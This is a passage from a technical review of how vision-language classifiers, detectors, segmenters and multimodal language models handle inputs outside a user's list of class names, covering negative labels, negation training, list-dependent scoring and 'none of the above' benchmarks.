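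*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) found real cases of this in CSP, a later version of NegLabel that adds phrases built from adjectives. For one ImageNet photo of a daisy, the similarity was 0.319 to the listed name "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". If these were the only two names, the photo's NegLabel score would be 1/(1 + exp(2.9)), or about 0.05. CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so a negative label that names a kind of listed thing will often have a higher similarity than the listed name.

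Place names cause similar errors. A photo of a beach had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "costa rica", although it wasn't taken in Costa Rica. Other negative labels are true of the picture. A photo of a bee on a flower matched "tickseed sunflower" better than "bee".

NegRefine deals with the first two problems by asking a language model whether each negative label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten listed names most similar to it. With the ImageNet list, the proper-noun check removed 1,749 labels and the subcategory check removed 307, together about a quarter of the negative labels.

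When a language model decides what each class name covers, the user may disagree with the result. For example, the filter removed the label "calendula" as a kind of "daisy". Calendulas belong to the daisy family, but many gardeners would call them marigolds. If a user means only true daisies, a calendula is an unknown input, and the filter has removed the label most likely to detect it.

For the bee, Ansari and colleagues add a second score. They join each of the five best listed names with each of the five best negative labels, as in "bee and tickseed sunflower", and compare how well the joint phrase and the negative label alone match the picture. Adding "bee" raised the similarity from 0.319 to 0.344, which suggests that "bee" describes something the flower's name left out. By this score, a picture looks unknown if no listed name improves the description.

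Adding the joint phrases to CSP lowered the share of unknown images accepted from 69% to 64% on NINCO, a collection of classes close to ImageNet's, even though "dog and tundra" might also describe a wolf in the snow better than "tundra" does. Averaged over four collections, the share fell from 34.5% with CSP to 31.9% with the filter alone, 31.7% with the joint phrases alone and 30.1% with both. With a list of only ten classes, NegRefine did slightly worse than CSP, though both accepted fewer than 4% of the unknown images.

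### Why "not a dog" is hard to use

Negating the listed names avoids the difficulty of finding other words to use as negative labels. Fort and colleagues tried the simplest version, which puts "the opposite of" in front of each listed name, and it did worse than using no negative labels. AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.614 with the CIFAR-100 names as the list, and from 0.892 to 0.719 with the CIFAR-10 names.

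CLIP's training is part of the reason. "Not a dog" doesn't describe any particular thing, and people who post photos describe what is in them, so captions contain few negations. A negated phrase about dogs also still contains the word "dog". *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared photos of dogs with ordinary and negated phrases about dogs and cats. For plain CLIP, the similarities to all four kinds of phrase were mixed together.

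The scheme would fail even if the model understood negation perfectly. A photo of a dog is both "not a cat" and "not a truck". If the list has 100 names, 99 of the negated phrases are true of a photo that shows one listed class, and all 100 are true of a photo that shows an unknown one. An input is unknown only if *every* negated phrase is true of it, but a softmax total adds up the matches as if one were enough.

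CLIPN addresses both problems. It keeps CLIP's two encoders fixed and trains a copy of the text encoder on negated captions, such as "a photo without [caption]". For each image in a batch, training treats the negation of the image's own caption as false and the negations of the other captions as true. A second training objective pushes each caption away from its own negation. CLIPN can also replace words like "without" with 16 learned vectors.

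Some of the targets in this training are wrong. If two photos in a batch of 2,048 both show dogs, CLIPN is rewarded for matching the first to "a photo without" the dog in the second. Such cases should be a minority because most other captions in a batch have nothing to do with the image, but for the same reason CLIPN trains on few close pairs, such as dogs and wolves.

After training, the system can ask about one name at a time. For each listed name j, it computes

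qⱼ = exp(noⱼ/τ) / [exp(yesⱼ/τ) + exp(noⱼ/τ)]

where yesⱼ and noⱼ are the picture's similarities to the ordinary and the negated phrase. The value qⱼ is the share that goes to "not j". There are two rules for turning these values into a verdict.

- **Competing to win** finds the closest listed name and rejects the picture if q for that name is above 0.5.
- **Agreeing to differ** creates an unknown class. If pⱼ is the ordinary softmax share of name j, the share of the unknown class is 1 minus the sum of pⱼ × (1 − qⱼ) over the whole list.

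Suppose a wolf gets ordinary shares of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and q is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.95 for "cat". The first rule rejects the wolf because 0.7 is above 0.5. The second gives the unknown class 1 − (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05), or 0.725. Wang and colleagues describe the listed shares as shrinking to make room for the unknown class, which would leave "dog" with 0.27, and the rule would reject the wolf. But their formula compares 0.725 with the original 0.9, so it accepts the wolf. With a short list, where the top share is often close to 1, the formula as written would rarely reject anything.

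Neither rule needs pictures of the listed classes to set a threshold, which helps a user who has only typed some names. With the CIFAR-10 classes as the list and CIFAR-100 images as the unknowns, the "agreeing to differ" rule accepted 45 unknown images. The top softmax share accepted 666, 410 and 171 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. However, the comparison doesn't count how many known images each rule rejected, so a system that rejected every image would get the best possible score, zero.

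Ansari and colleagues tested all these methods on the same CLIP design with the ImageNet class names. They left out some of the usual test collections because, in an earlier inspection, 59.5% of sampled images in Places, a collection of scenes, and 25.6% in Textures showed an ImageNet class. Such images are known inputs, so a method is right to accept them. The table gives each method's FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted.

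| Method | Plants and other wildlife (iNaturalist) | Classes close to ImageNet's (NINCO) | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 91.0% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 79.3% | 52.6% |
| CLIPN | 19.1% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 68.7% | 35.1% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 68.7% | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 62.0% | 30.1% |

Distant words almost eliminate errors on the wildlife photos, which are mostly of plants. On NINCO, CLIPN does slightly better than NegLabel, which makes sense if distant words help mainly with distant classes. But even the best method accepts more than 60% of the NINCO images. All these results come from a mid-sized CLIP model, and a stronger one would probably separate close classes better.

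### An unknown class for detectors

An object detector must classify each region of a photo. *NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to detectors, using a language model to propose candidates and CLIP-style text similarity to compare each candidate with every listed name. *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) instead generates an "unknown" embedding that corresponds to no word.

Their task requires the detector to find three kinds of objects: those from classes it saw in training, those from classes it never saw but whose names the user supplies, and all others, which it should label "out of vocabulary". This applies the list-relative definition to each object.

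OOVDet builds its unknown class in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes many variants of a description for each listed class. Their embeddings form a cloud, which the method models as a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It draws random points from this distribution and keeps the least likely one as the embedding for "unknown".
2. During training, it picks out regions of photos about which the detector seems most uncertain and treats them as examples of unknown objects.
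3. It penalises the detector whenever the features of those regions lie too close to the dense clusters of features from listed classes.

The training uses labelled boxes for the seen classes, so this method takes more work than typing a list. Su and colleagues report that it raised recall, the share of unlisted objects that the detector finds, by 4.77% to 8.70% over earlier methods, depending on the test, without reducing performance on the listed classes.

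The method assumes that unknown objects lie in sparse regions of the embedding space. In Su and colleagues' example, a street scene with the list "car", "traffic light" and "traffic sign", a pedestrian is an unknown object. But people are among the most photographed subjects, so the region around "person" should be one of the most crowded in an embedding space learned from web captions. The assumption is therefore false for pedestrians if it applies to everything the model has learned.

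In practice, the third step measures density only from the features of listed classes. Each listed example adds an amount proportional to exp(−d²/2h²), where d is its distance from the region and h sets how quickly its influence fades. With h = 1, the nearest car adds only 0.0003 at a pedestrian 4 away, so the pedestrian lies in a sparse region. A car adds 0.88 at an unlisted van 0.5 away, so the van lies in a dense region among the cars.

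"Sparse" therefore means "far from the listed classes". This criterion picks out pedestrians even if they are common, but misses vans even if they are rare. The second step doesn't help much with vans either, because a detector that confidently labels them "car" is unlikely to select them as examples of unknown objects.

### Whether a named thing is in the picture

SAM 3 has no unknown class, but it does have a way of returning nothing. Given a phrase such as "cup", it scores each candidate outline on the assumption that there is a cup somewhere in the picture. Its presence score separately estimates whether that assumption is true, and the model multiplies the two:

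score of an outline = presence score × match score if the thing is present

The separation makes sense because the two judgements need different evidence. A system can find the most cup-like object by comparing the objects in a photo with one another, but some object always ranks first, even if none is a cup. To decide whether there is a cup at all, the system has to look at the whole scene.

Suppose the photo shows a vase, the outline that best matches "cup" has a match score of 0.8, and the presence score for "cup" is 0.1. The product is 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the outline. The same multiplication can hide a correct answer. If a photo does contain a cup and the model outlines it with a match score of 0.95, a mistaken presence score of 0.4 lowers the product to 0.38, so the threshold removes the correct outline and the user sees nothing.

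A presence score measures whether a named class appears in the image, whereas an input is unknown if it shows an object that no name in the list covers. For the list "bowl" and "cup", four photos taken against a bare wall show how these two conditions differ.

| What the photo shows | Is "bowl" absent? | Is "cup" absent? | Is there an unnamed object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wall | Yes | Yes | No |
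| A vase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bowl | No | Yes | No |
| A bowl and a vase | No | Yes | Yes |

Perfect presence scores would be the same for the wall and the vase, and the same for the bowl with and without the vase. This isn't a problem if every photo shows exactly one object, because the object is unnamed exactly when every listed name is absent. For photos with several objects, a system would have to outline everything in the picture, remove the outlines that match a listed name, and report the rest as unknown. It would then wrongly report a cup as unknown if the cup's presence score was too low, even though its correct name is on the list.

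## How the other names on the list change the verdict

Whether a name applies to an input does not depend on the other names on the list. Under the definition of an unknown input, adding a name should therefore change the verdict only when the new name applies to the input and no earlier name did. For example, adding "vase" to a list of "bowl" and "cup" should change a vase from unknown to known, but leave bowls and cups known and a fork unknown.

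Many systems break this rule. In some, the scores for all the names must add up to a fixed total, so adding a name lowers the other scores. In others, the typed names affect the visual features, so a different list gives the system different evidence about the same object.

### Competition for a fixed total

The wolf photo from the earlier example had a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.21 to "cat", which gave "dog" a softmax share of about 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. Suppose the user adds "wolf", with a similarity of 0.29. Dividing by the temperature turns the 0.03 lead of "wolf" over "dog" into 3. Since exp(3) is about 20, the share of "dog" falls to roughly 1/21, or 0.05, although its similarity to the photo is still 0.26.

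That change does no harm, because "wolf" is the right name. A photo of a husky might have similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.29 to "husky" (these numbers are also invented).

| Photo | List | Share of "dog" | Share of the added name | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Wolf | dog, cat, wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Husky | dog, cat | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
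| Husky | dog, cat, husky | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the husky under the first list and rejects it under the second. The husky is a known input both times, and the second list contains a more exact name for it. The system rejects it because "dog" and "husky" are both right and split the total score between them.

At a temperature of 1, the number of names matters more than which names they are. The husky's top share falls from 0.52 to 0.35, mostly because three names now split the total instead of two. CLIP's similarities nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so with three names the top share can hardly exceed 0.38. If a user set a threshold of 0.51 for two names and then added a third, the system would reject every picture.

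The raw highest similarity has no such total. Adding a name can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so it never causes an accepted picture to be rejected. But each extra name gives an unknown input another chance to pass the threshold. NegLabel, which adds up the shares of all the listed names, behaves similarly as long as its negative labels stay the same, because a new listed name can only increase the list's total. However, NegLabel picks its negative labels by their distance from the list, so a longer list may also change them.

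The other names on the list also affect which name a system returns, even without softmax. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022), a CLIP model named 81.2% of insect photos correctly when the list contained only insects. When the list also included 19 other groups of classes, accuracy fell to 57.0%. The right name was on the list in both tests, so the photos were known inputs each time. Adding just three names severely reduced accuracy when the experimenters chose them for that purpose.

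### Names that alter the visual features

CLIP computes an image's embedding before comparing it with any name, so adding a name can't change the embedding. In early-fusion detectors such as Grounding DINO and LLMDet, adding a name can change the image features. *The Cost of Omission* (Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect when a user lists only eight of COCO's 80 classes.

A large Grounding DINO model was scored on the same eight classes in the same 5,000 photos, once with all 80 names typed and once with only the eight. Its AP50, which is average precision under a loose requirement on how well the boxes fit, was 16.2 points lower with the short list. The model also reported 52 of every 100 unlisted objects as a listed class. With a single name on the list, the drop in AP50 reached 19.4 points.

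The short list changed which detector was best. With all 80 names, LLMDet scored 76.0 and WeDetect, whose visual features don't depend on the text, scored 70.9. With eight names, LLMDet fell to 63.6 and WeDetect scored 73.1. Someone who wants to find only bowls and cups would therefore choose the wrong detector if they relied on a benchmark that always supplies the full list.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether competition between names explains the loss, since a vase can't be labelled "vase" if that name is missing. They gave Grounding DINO all 80 names as input but let it answer with only the eight, and it scored 72.3. When it could answer with any of the 80 and a program then discarded the unwanted answers, it scored 72.0. The benefit of the long list therefore comes almost entirely from including the names in the input, and letting the model answer with them adds nothing.

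Another control tested whether the meaning of the extra names mattered or only their number. The researchers added either the names of other things in the photo or the same number of names of things not in it, and in both cases allowed only the original eight names as answers. Adding the names of things in the photo raised AP50 by 12.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for the names of absent things.

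The researchers also removed one name at a time, using 587 labelled objects in 400 photos. The detector was 27.9 percentage points more likely to report an object as another class when they removed that object's own name than when they removed the name of something absent. When they held the final classifier fixed, so that the removal could affect only the features, the increase was still 16.4 points. Most of that remaining increase arose just before classification, at the stage where the detector adds information from the typed words to candidate regions.

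OWLv2 is a useful comparison because it computes its visual features without using the names. Removing a name didn't change its output when the classifier was fixed, but in the ordinary setting the same removal made a wrong report 24.7 points more likely. The model labels the region around a vase "vase" when that name is listed and gives it the next-best name when it isn't.

The short list nevertheless left OWLv2's AP50 for the eight classes almost unchanged. OWLv2 gives a vase the same "bowl" score whether or not "vase" is listed, so the extra "bowl" reports probably rank below most real bowls, and a threshold can remove many of them. Grounding DINO can give the vase a higher "bowl" score when "vase" is missing, which makes the false report harder to separate from a real bowl.

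### Why the choice of extra name matters

At the stage where Grounding DINO is most sensitive, each candidate region receives a weighted average of contributions from the typed words, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the region around a vase weights "vase" and "bowl" equally, and the contribution from "vase" alone would change the region's bowl score by −2, while the one from "bowl" alone would change it by +1. The average change is −0.5. If the user deletes "vase", all the weight goes to "bowl" and the change is +1, so the bowl score ends up 1.5 higher than it was with both words.

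A meaningless filler word in place of "vase" could take the same half of the weight. If its contribution is 0, the average change is +0.5, which is better than +1 but worse than −0.5. The change in score depends on both how much weight a word takes and whether its contribution pushes the score up or down. Zhang and colleagues predicted the change from both, and for the large Grounding DINO model their predictions closely matched the order of the measured changes (a rank correlation of 0.94). The weight alone predicted the changes less well.

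Their remedy, NoM, is the method mentioned earlier, in which CLIP proposes up to eight context names from a bank of 1,203. A filter then removes any that are closely related to a listed name in WordNet, such as synonyms, subtypes and parts. The detector takes the remaining names as input but cannot return them as labels.

NoM recovered 79% of the lost AP50 for Grounding DINO and 66% for LLMDet. It also reduced false reports in photos that contained nothing on the list. With one absent class listed, Grounding DINO made at least one false report in 94% of photos without NoM and in 10% with it. With eight absent classes, the figures were 99% and 42%. These counts use the same low threshold of 0.05 as the takeover counts.

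The filter is there for much the same reason that the husky lost out to "dog" and "husky". A context name can lower a listed name's score even when the context name can never be the answer. In one photo, "train" was on the list and CLIP had suggested "bullet train" and three similar names. The detector reported the train only after the filter removed those four names.

NoM does not always help. It lowered AP50 by 2.3 points for Grounding DINO and 0.9 for LLMDet when the user had already typed all 80 names. Two of the eight text-conditioned detectors in the study showed no measurable loss from a short list, so NoM had nothing to recover for them. Knowing that a detector uses text early is not enough to infer the loss, so it has to be measured for each detector.

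A longer list of names can improve how a model processes an image even when it lowers the model's overall score. Zhang and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-VL, which writes its boxes out as text, by putting the list before the image and allowing only eight labels. The model's F1, a score that penalises both missed objects and false reports, was 37.5 with eight names in the list and 28.3 with all 80. When they kept the long list but substituted the image features from the short-list run, F1 fell further, to 25.8. The long list therefore helped slightly while the model processed the image, but did much more harm while it wrote the answer.

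### False alarms in a search for missing people

A short list can cause practical problems. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for drones that search forests for missing people. An operator might type only "person", or also list belongings that could be clues, such as clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags. A jacket on the forest floor is not a person, so it is an unknown input with the first list, but it is a known one with the second because that list includes clothes.

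The researchers ran both lists on 4,400 forest photos with no people in them. Nearly all the photos showed belongings. They used detectors in their original form and after further training on forest photos. The table gives the number of false "person" reports that scored at least 0.25.

| Detector | Only "person" | "Person" and five belongings |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, original | 3,977 | 1,467 |
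| Grounding DINO, further trained | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP, original | 89,942 | 91,457 |
| GLIP, further trained | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo, original | 3,686 | 2,642 |
| OmDet-Turbo, further trained | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2, further trained | 216 | 216 |

With only "person" on the list, 79% of the further-trained Grounding DINO's false reports were on belongings. The detector may label a jacket "person" because it has no better name available. Kim and colleagues write that the drops in false reports after belongings were listed are "consistent with, but do not establish" this explanation. Their caution is justified, because listing the belongings cut the further-trained GLIP's false reports by about 25,000, but only about 4,000 of those had been on belongings. Most of the reduction was therefore elsewhere in the photos, perhaps because the extra names changed the features.

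The further training also complicates the comparison because it always used the full list of six names, so a list with only "person" was unfamiliar to the detectors afterwards. This may partly explain why Grounding DINO made more false reports with the short list after training than before. This problem doesn't affect the original detectors, and their reductions were much smaller, with none for GLIP.

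Listing the belongings can also make a detector miss a real person. At a threshold of 0.5, the original OmDet-Turbo missed up to 36% of the people it had found with only "person" on the list, depending on which names the researchers added. After further training, it missed at most 2.3%. OWLv2's "person" detections hardly changed with the list, so an operator using it could add "gloves" without any real risk of losing those detections.

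### An error guarantee that fails when the list grows

Some systems come with a statistical guarantee about their errors, and changing the list of names can break it. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, studied segmenters, which assign a class to each pixel. For each pixel, their systems return every name that scores above a threshold, rather than a single name. A pixel counts as an error if its correct name is missing from this set.

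A method called conformal risk control sets the threshold from n labelled images. If L₁ to Lₙ are the fractions of pixels in error in each image, it chooses the highest threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

With 99 images, the fractions may add up to at most 9, which is an average of 9.1%. The expected error on a new image is then at most 10%, provided that the image comes from the same source as the labelled ones and is scored in the same way.

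Adding names violates that last assumption. Munim and colleagues set thresholds using the 150 standard classes of ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor photos, and then extended the list to 845 names. For four of the five segmenters, the error on pixels of the original 150 classes rose to between 13.8% and 15.4%, and it exceeded 10% in all 500 random splits of the images.

A user would hardly notice the failure. In one version of the segmenter CAT-Seg, the average number of names per pixel rose only from 1.91 to 2.16, but keeping the error below 10% would have required 3.47. The fifth segmenter, SED, kept the error below 10% but returned 8.8 names per pixel when 5.3 would have been enough.

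Both kinds of interference contribute. One of the segmenters, FC-CLIP, applies softmax over the whole list, as in the husky example. CAT-Seg and SED refine the evidence for each name by comparing it with the evidence for the others, so adding a name can raise or lower the existing scores. CAT-Seg also keeps only the 256 most promising names for each part of an image, which can eliminate the correct one. In a test on 400 images, switching this step off lowered the error of one version from 15.9% to 7.7%.

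The user could set a new threshold after every change to the list, but that requires labelled images and knowing the new list in advance. Setting it once for the longest possible list is unreliable. With a threshold set for all 845 names, SED's error reached 18.8% on shorter lists that varied from image to image.

Munim and colleagues instead compare each name with a fixed reference bank of about 700 names, so its score doesn't depend on the other names the user types. For the husky photo, suppose for simplicity that the bank contains only "goat", with a similarity of 0.22. The similarity for "dog" is 0.05 higher. Dividing that gap by a temperature of 0.01 gives 5, so "dog" gets a score of 148/149, or 0.99. Adding "husky" to the user's list doesn't change that score, because "husky" isn't in the bank.

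With such scores, a threshold set for the original list gives the same errors on the original classes however many names are added. In the tests, all five converted segmenters kept their error rates below 10% at every list length. Compared with setting a new threshold, the conversion added at most one extra name per pixel for CAT-Seg and SED, and about three for FC-CLIP on ADE20K. One version of CAT-Seg also took 3.7 times as long to run.

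The guarantee holds on average over images and covers only pixels whose class was on the original list. With the threshold set on the 150 standard classes, the same converted version of CAT-Seg missed 34% of the pixels in the added classes. The guarantee also doesn't cover unknown inputs, since their correct name isn't on any list and they don't enter the calculation.

A stable score can still be wrong. Suppose the wolf photo also has a similarity of 0.22 to "goat". Its score for "dog" is then about 0.98, whether or not the user lists "wolf". With the ordinary softmax, adding "wolf" at least reduced the "dog" score to 0.05.

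### Rewording a name

The verdict can change even when the user replaces a name with another for nearly the same class. In the husky example, suppose the user types "sled dog" instead of "husky", and the photo's similarity to that phrase is only 0.23. The top share, which belongs to "dog" on both lists, rises from 0.88 to 0.98. That is above the threshold of 0.9, so the photo is now accepted.

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested wording more systematically with CLIP and a score that uses negative labels. They replaced the prompts for the listed classes with synonyms, paraphrases and differently structured sentences, and kept the negative labels fixed. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to wording but withstands most kinds of image noise.

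The conclusion about wording agrees with the earlier detector results on "human" and "person". The conclusion about noise may depend on the test, because Lee and colleagues took their unknown images from collections of plants, scenes and textures, which mostly differ a lot from ImageNet's classes. In Noda and colleagues' test with closely related classes, described earlier, corrupted images lowered AUROC sharply.

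Scoring each name independently doesn't solve this problem. Kim and colleagues replaced "person" with "hiker" in their list of six names and measured how well the detectors found people. GLIP's average precision fell from 56.8 to 22.2. OWLv2, which the other names hardly affect, dropped only from 58.0 to 56.5 in its original form, but from 59.0 to 44.7 after further training on forest photos. An operator looking for a lost hiker could reasonably type either word, although "hiker" is a narrower class.

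### When a contrast between names is useful

The results for segmenters count against scoring each name on its own. When Munim and colleagues compared each name only with itself, a version of CAT-Seg had to return 82 names per pixel to stay below the 10% target. With the reference bank, it needed about six. A score for "dog" is hard to interpret without knowing how well other names fit the same pixels.

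The need for contrast is clearest when the list has only one name. Many segmenters give each pixel the best-fitting name on the list, so if the only name is "boat", they label the whole photo "boat". In *Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues (2024) point out that a threshold doesn't reliably fix this, because one that works for some names or collections often fails for others. Boats also tend to appear on water, and a model that learned from captions of whole photos had little opportunity to separate the two, so it may mark some of the water as boat.

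Adding "water" to the list gives the water pixels a better match and sharpens the outline of the boat. The program then discards everything labelled "water", leaving only the boat. Wysoczańska and colleagues generate such contrasting names automatically, either from the captions in the model's training data or using a language model, and report better results with seven segmentation methods or backbones (the underlying networks).

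Earlier systems often used the word "background" as a general contrast, which works because the word is very common in web captions and appears with varied images. But it isn't specific to what the user is looking for, and it can include the thing the user wants. If the user types "tree", for example, the model may have learned to associate trees with backgrounds. A fixed list of background things such as "sky" and "forest" has a related drawback, since the user can no longer ask for any of them.

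In these cases, the extra names help the system judge more accurately whether "boat" applies to a pixel, but they don't change which pixels show a boat. This contrast is useful, and the bank and NoM show that the names providing it needn't be on the user's list. But the choice of names matters. When Munim and colleagues applied their conversion to Grounding DINO, with only COCO's 80 class names as the bank, its accuracy in naming objects from added classes fell from 24–34% to 15–17% across three versions of the detector. Those results suggest that the names it could no longer compare had been providing useful information.

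The other names can also show which meaning of a word the user intends. In a list with "heron" and "stork", "crane" almost certainly means the bird, and in a list with "bulldozer" and "forklift" it means the machine. A photo of a construction crane should therefore be unknown for the first list and known for the second, even though both lists contain the word "crane". This is consistent with the definition, because the word stands for a different class on each list.

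CLIP can't use this clue, because it embeds each phrase separately and gives "crane" the same embedding on both lists. Adding "heron" only gives CLIP another name to match with photos of birds. A language model could instead read the whole list before any pictures arrive and replace "crane" with "crane, a wading bird", and the user could check the result. The meaning of each name would then be fixed, so adding "vase" should not affect whether the system accepts a crane.

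## Unknown inputs for models that answer in free text

CLIP can only return a name from the user's list. A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, takes a picture with written instructions and generates its answer word by word, so it can answer "wolf" even when the user has listed only "dog" and "cat". Whether "wolf" is an acceptable answer depends on the instructions.

| Instruction | Right answer for a wolf | What makes an input unknown |
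|---|---|---|
| Choose "dog" or "cat" | There isn't one | No listed name applies, and the model may not write that |
| Choose "dog" or "cat", or answer "none of these" | "None of these" | No listed name applies |
| Name the animal | "Wolf" | Nothing, because there is no list |

The wolf is an unknown input under the first two instructions, but only the second gives the model a permitted way to report it.

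### Answers that leave the list

Models don't always follow an instruction to choose a name from a list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gave four models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. The unknown inputs were the 1,345 of 31,250 images in which the study's annotators had found no ImageNet class. Every model wrote a name from outside the list more often for these images than for the rest.

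| Model | Off-list answers, all images | Off-list answers, images with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

An off-list answer is a poor sign of an unknown input. GPT-4o gave a listed answer for more than four fifths of the unknown images, and only about 13% of its off-list answers came from unknown images. Many of the others are probably different wordings for listed things. When a program replaced each of Qwen3-VL's off-list answers with the closest listed name in a text embedding space, about 39% of the replacements were correct.

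That replacement step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels from 75.4% to 76.4%, but for an unknown image it may discard a correct answer. ImageNet has no "seagull" class, and GPT-4o answered "seagull" for one photo. The step has to replace this with a listed name, such as "albatross". Even the annotators, who could mark an image as showing no listed class, labelled this one "albatross" and "mountain". Such errors don't affect the accuracy score, because any answer to the 1,345 images counts as correct. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers on listed classes, but it can't measure how well they reject inputs.

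Short lists can also make a model look more reliable than it is. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the right name 99.6% of the time when the three wrong names were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with the right one, and 74.7% when the list contained all 1,000 classes. With three random alternatives, a model can succeed by picking the least bad name, and deleting the right name from the list would show whether it did so.

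### Questions with the right answer removed

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, ran this test on multiple-choice questions about pictures. They started from an existing benchmark, MMBench, and removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the picture. They then made three kinds of unsolvable question and checked by hand that no option was right:

- **Absent answer:** they deleted the right option and kept the others (820 questions).
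- **Incompatible answer set:** they took all the options from a different question (919 questions).
- **Incompatible question:** they paired the question with an unrelated picture (356 questions).

An unlisted class corresponds most closely to an absent answer. If the question is "Which animal is this?" and the options are "dog" and "cat", both are sensible replies, but neither is correct for a wolf. A boat tested against a list of dog breeds also seems closer to an absent answer than to an incompatible answer set. Every option is far off, but each still names a kind of thing, whereas an incompatible set might offer colours in reply to a question about how many cows there are. The wolf and the boat are equally unknown relative to their lists, though the boat should be easier to reject.

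An example of an incompatible question is "Which breed is this dog?" asked about a picture of a boat. "None of these" would be true, but it would suggest a dog of some other breed. A better answer is that there is no dog. SAM 3's presence score similarly estimates whether the thing named by a single phrase is in the image.

The main measure is dual accuracy. A model gets credit only if it rejects the unsolvable question and answers the original version correctly, so a model that always answers "none of the above" scores zero. It must also succeed each time the options are reordered. For the first two kinds of question, the scoring accepts "none of the above", "I cannot answer" or the deleted option itself, so a model shown a wolf would pass by answering "wolf". A person would welcome that answer because it identifies the name to add, but a program designed for "none of these" would need a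 rule to handle it.

Miyai and colleagues tried three prompts on 22 models. The first gave no hint that the question might be unsolvable, the second added "None of the above" as an option, and the third told the model to give that answer if every option was wrong. The table shows dual accuracy on the absent-answer questions for five of the models. Its first column gives accuracy on the original questions alone, which is the upper limit on dual accuracy.

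| Model | Original questions | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 59.3% |

InternVL2-40B's 67.9% was the best absent-answer result of any model. The extra option made LLaVA-NeXT-34B worse, possibly because that prompt also told models to reply with only a letter, so they couldn't discuss the options.

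With no hint, GPT-4o did worst on absent answers, the case closest to an unlisted class. It scored 45.6% on these, 56.1% on incompatible answer sets and 65.2% on incompatible questions. The three sets contain different questions, but easier questions can't explain this order, because GPT-4o's accuracy on the original versions follows the reverse order, at 83.2%, 80.5% and 76.4% respectively.

A model can fail here because it misreads the picture or because it doesn't choose "none of the above" when it should. To separate these causes, Miyai and colleagues put the answer in the prompt. For example, they might tell a model that there are three cows, then offer "two", "four", "eight" and "none of the above". GPT-4o mostly chose correctly, so its remaining difficulty was mainly in understanding pictures. LLaVA-OneVision and two other open models did very poorly even though they didn't need the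 picture to answer.

Asking GPT-4o to review its own first answer raised the share of absent answers it detected from 52.3% to 75.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.2% to 69.8%. Raising a threshold on a CLIP score similarly detects more unknown inputs but rejects more known ones.

### Newer results on "none of the above"

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar test with questions about videos. The table gives results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Each figure after the first column is the share of questions for which the model reported that the right answer was missing.

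| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | "None of the above" offered | Told it may answer "none" | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL (7B) | 68.0% | 40.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 27.5% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 74.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

EgoSchema questions have five options, so random guessing would select "none of the above" 20% of the time. InternVL3 chose it half as often, despite having the best accuracy of the four models on ordinary questions. The near-zero figures in the last column are weaker evidence against the models, because the prompt asked them to select an answer. A model that detected the problem but followed the instruction would also score zero.

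Asking the models to check each option against the video before answering helped a lot. On Video-MME, another set of questions, it raised Qwen3-VL's detection rate from 17.4% to 48.2% when "none of the above" was an option. But the detection rate doesn't measure how often the same prompt makes a model reject a right answer that is among the options. Dual accuracy would include those errors.

Showing the models more frames of each video made them more accurate on ordinary questions but worse at noticing when the right answer was missing from the options. Wang and colleagues think richer input helps a model match options to the video but makes it scrutinize them less. A simpler possibility is that more frames contain more moments that partly fit a wrong option, just as a cluttered photo gives a classifier more chances to find something resembling a listed class.

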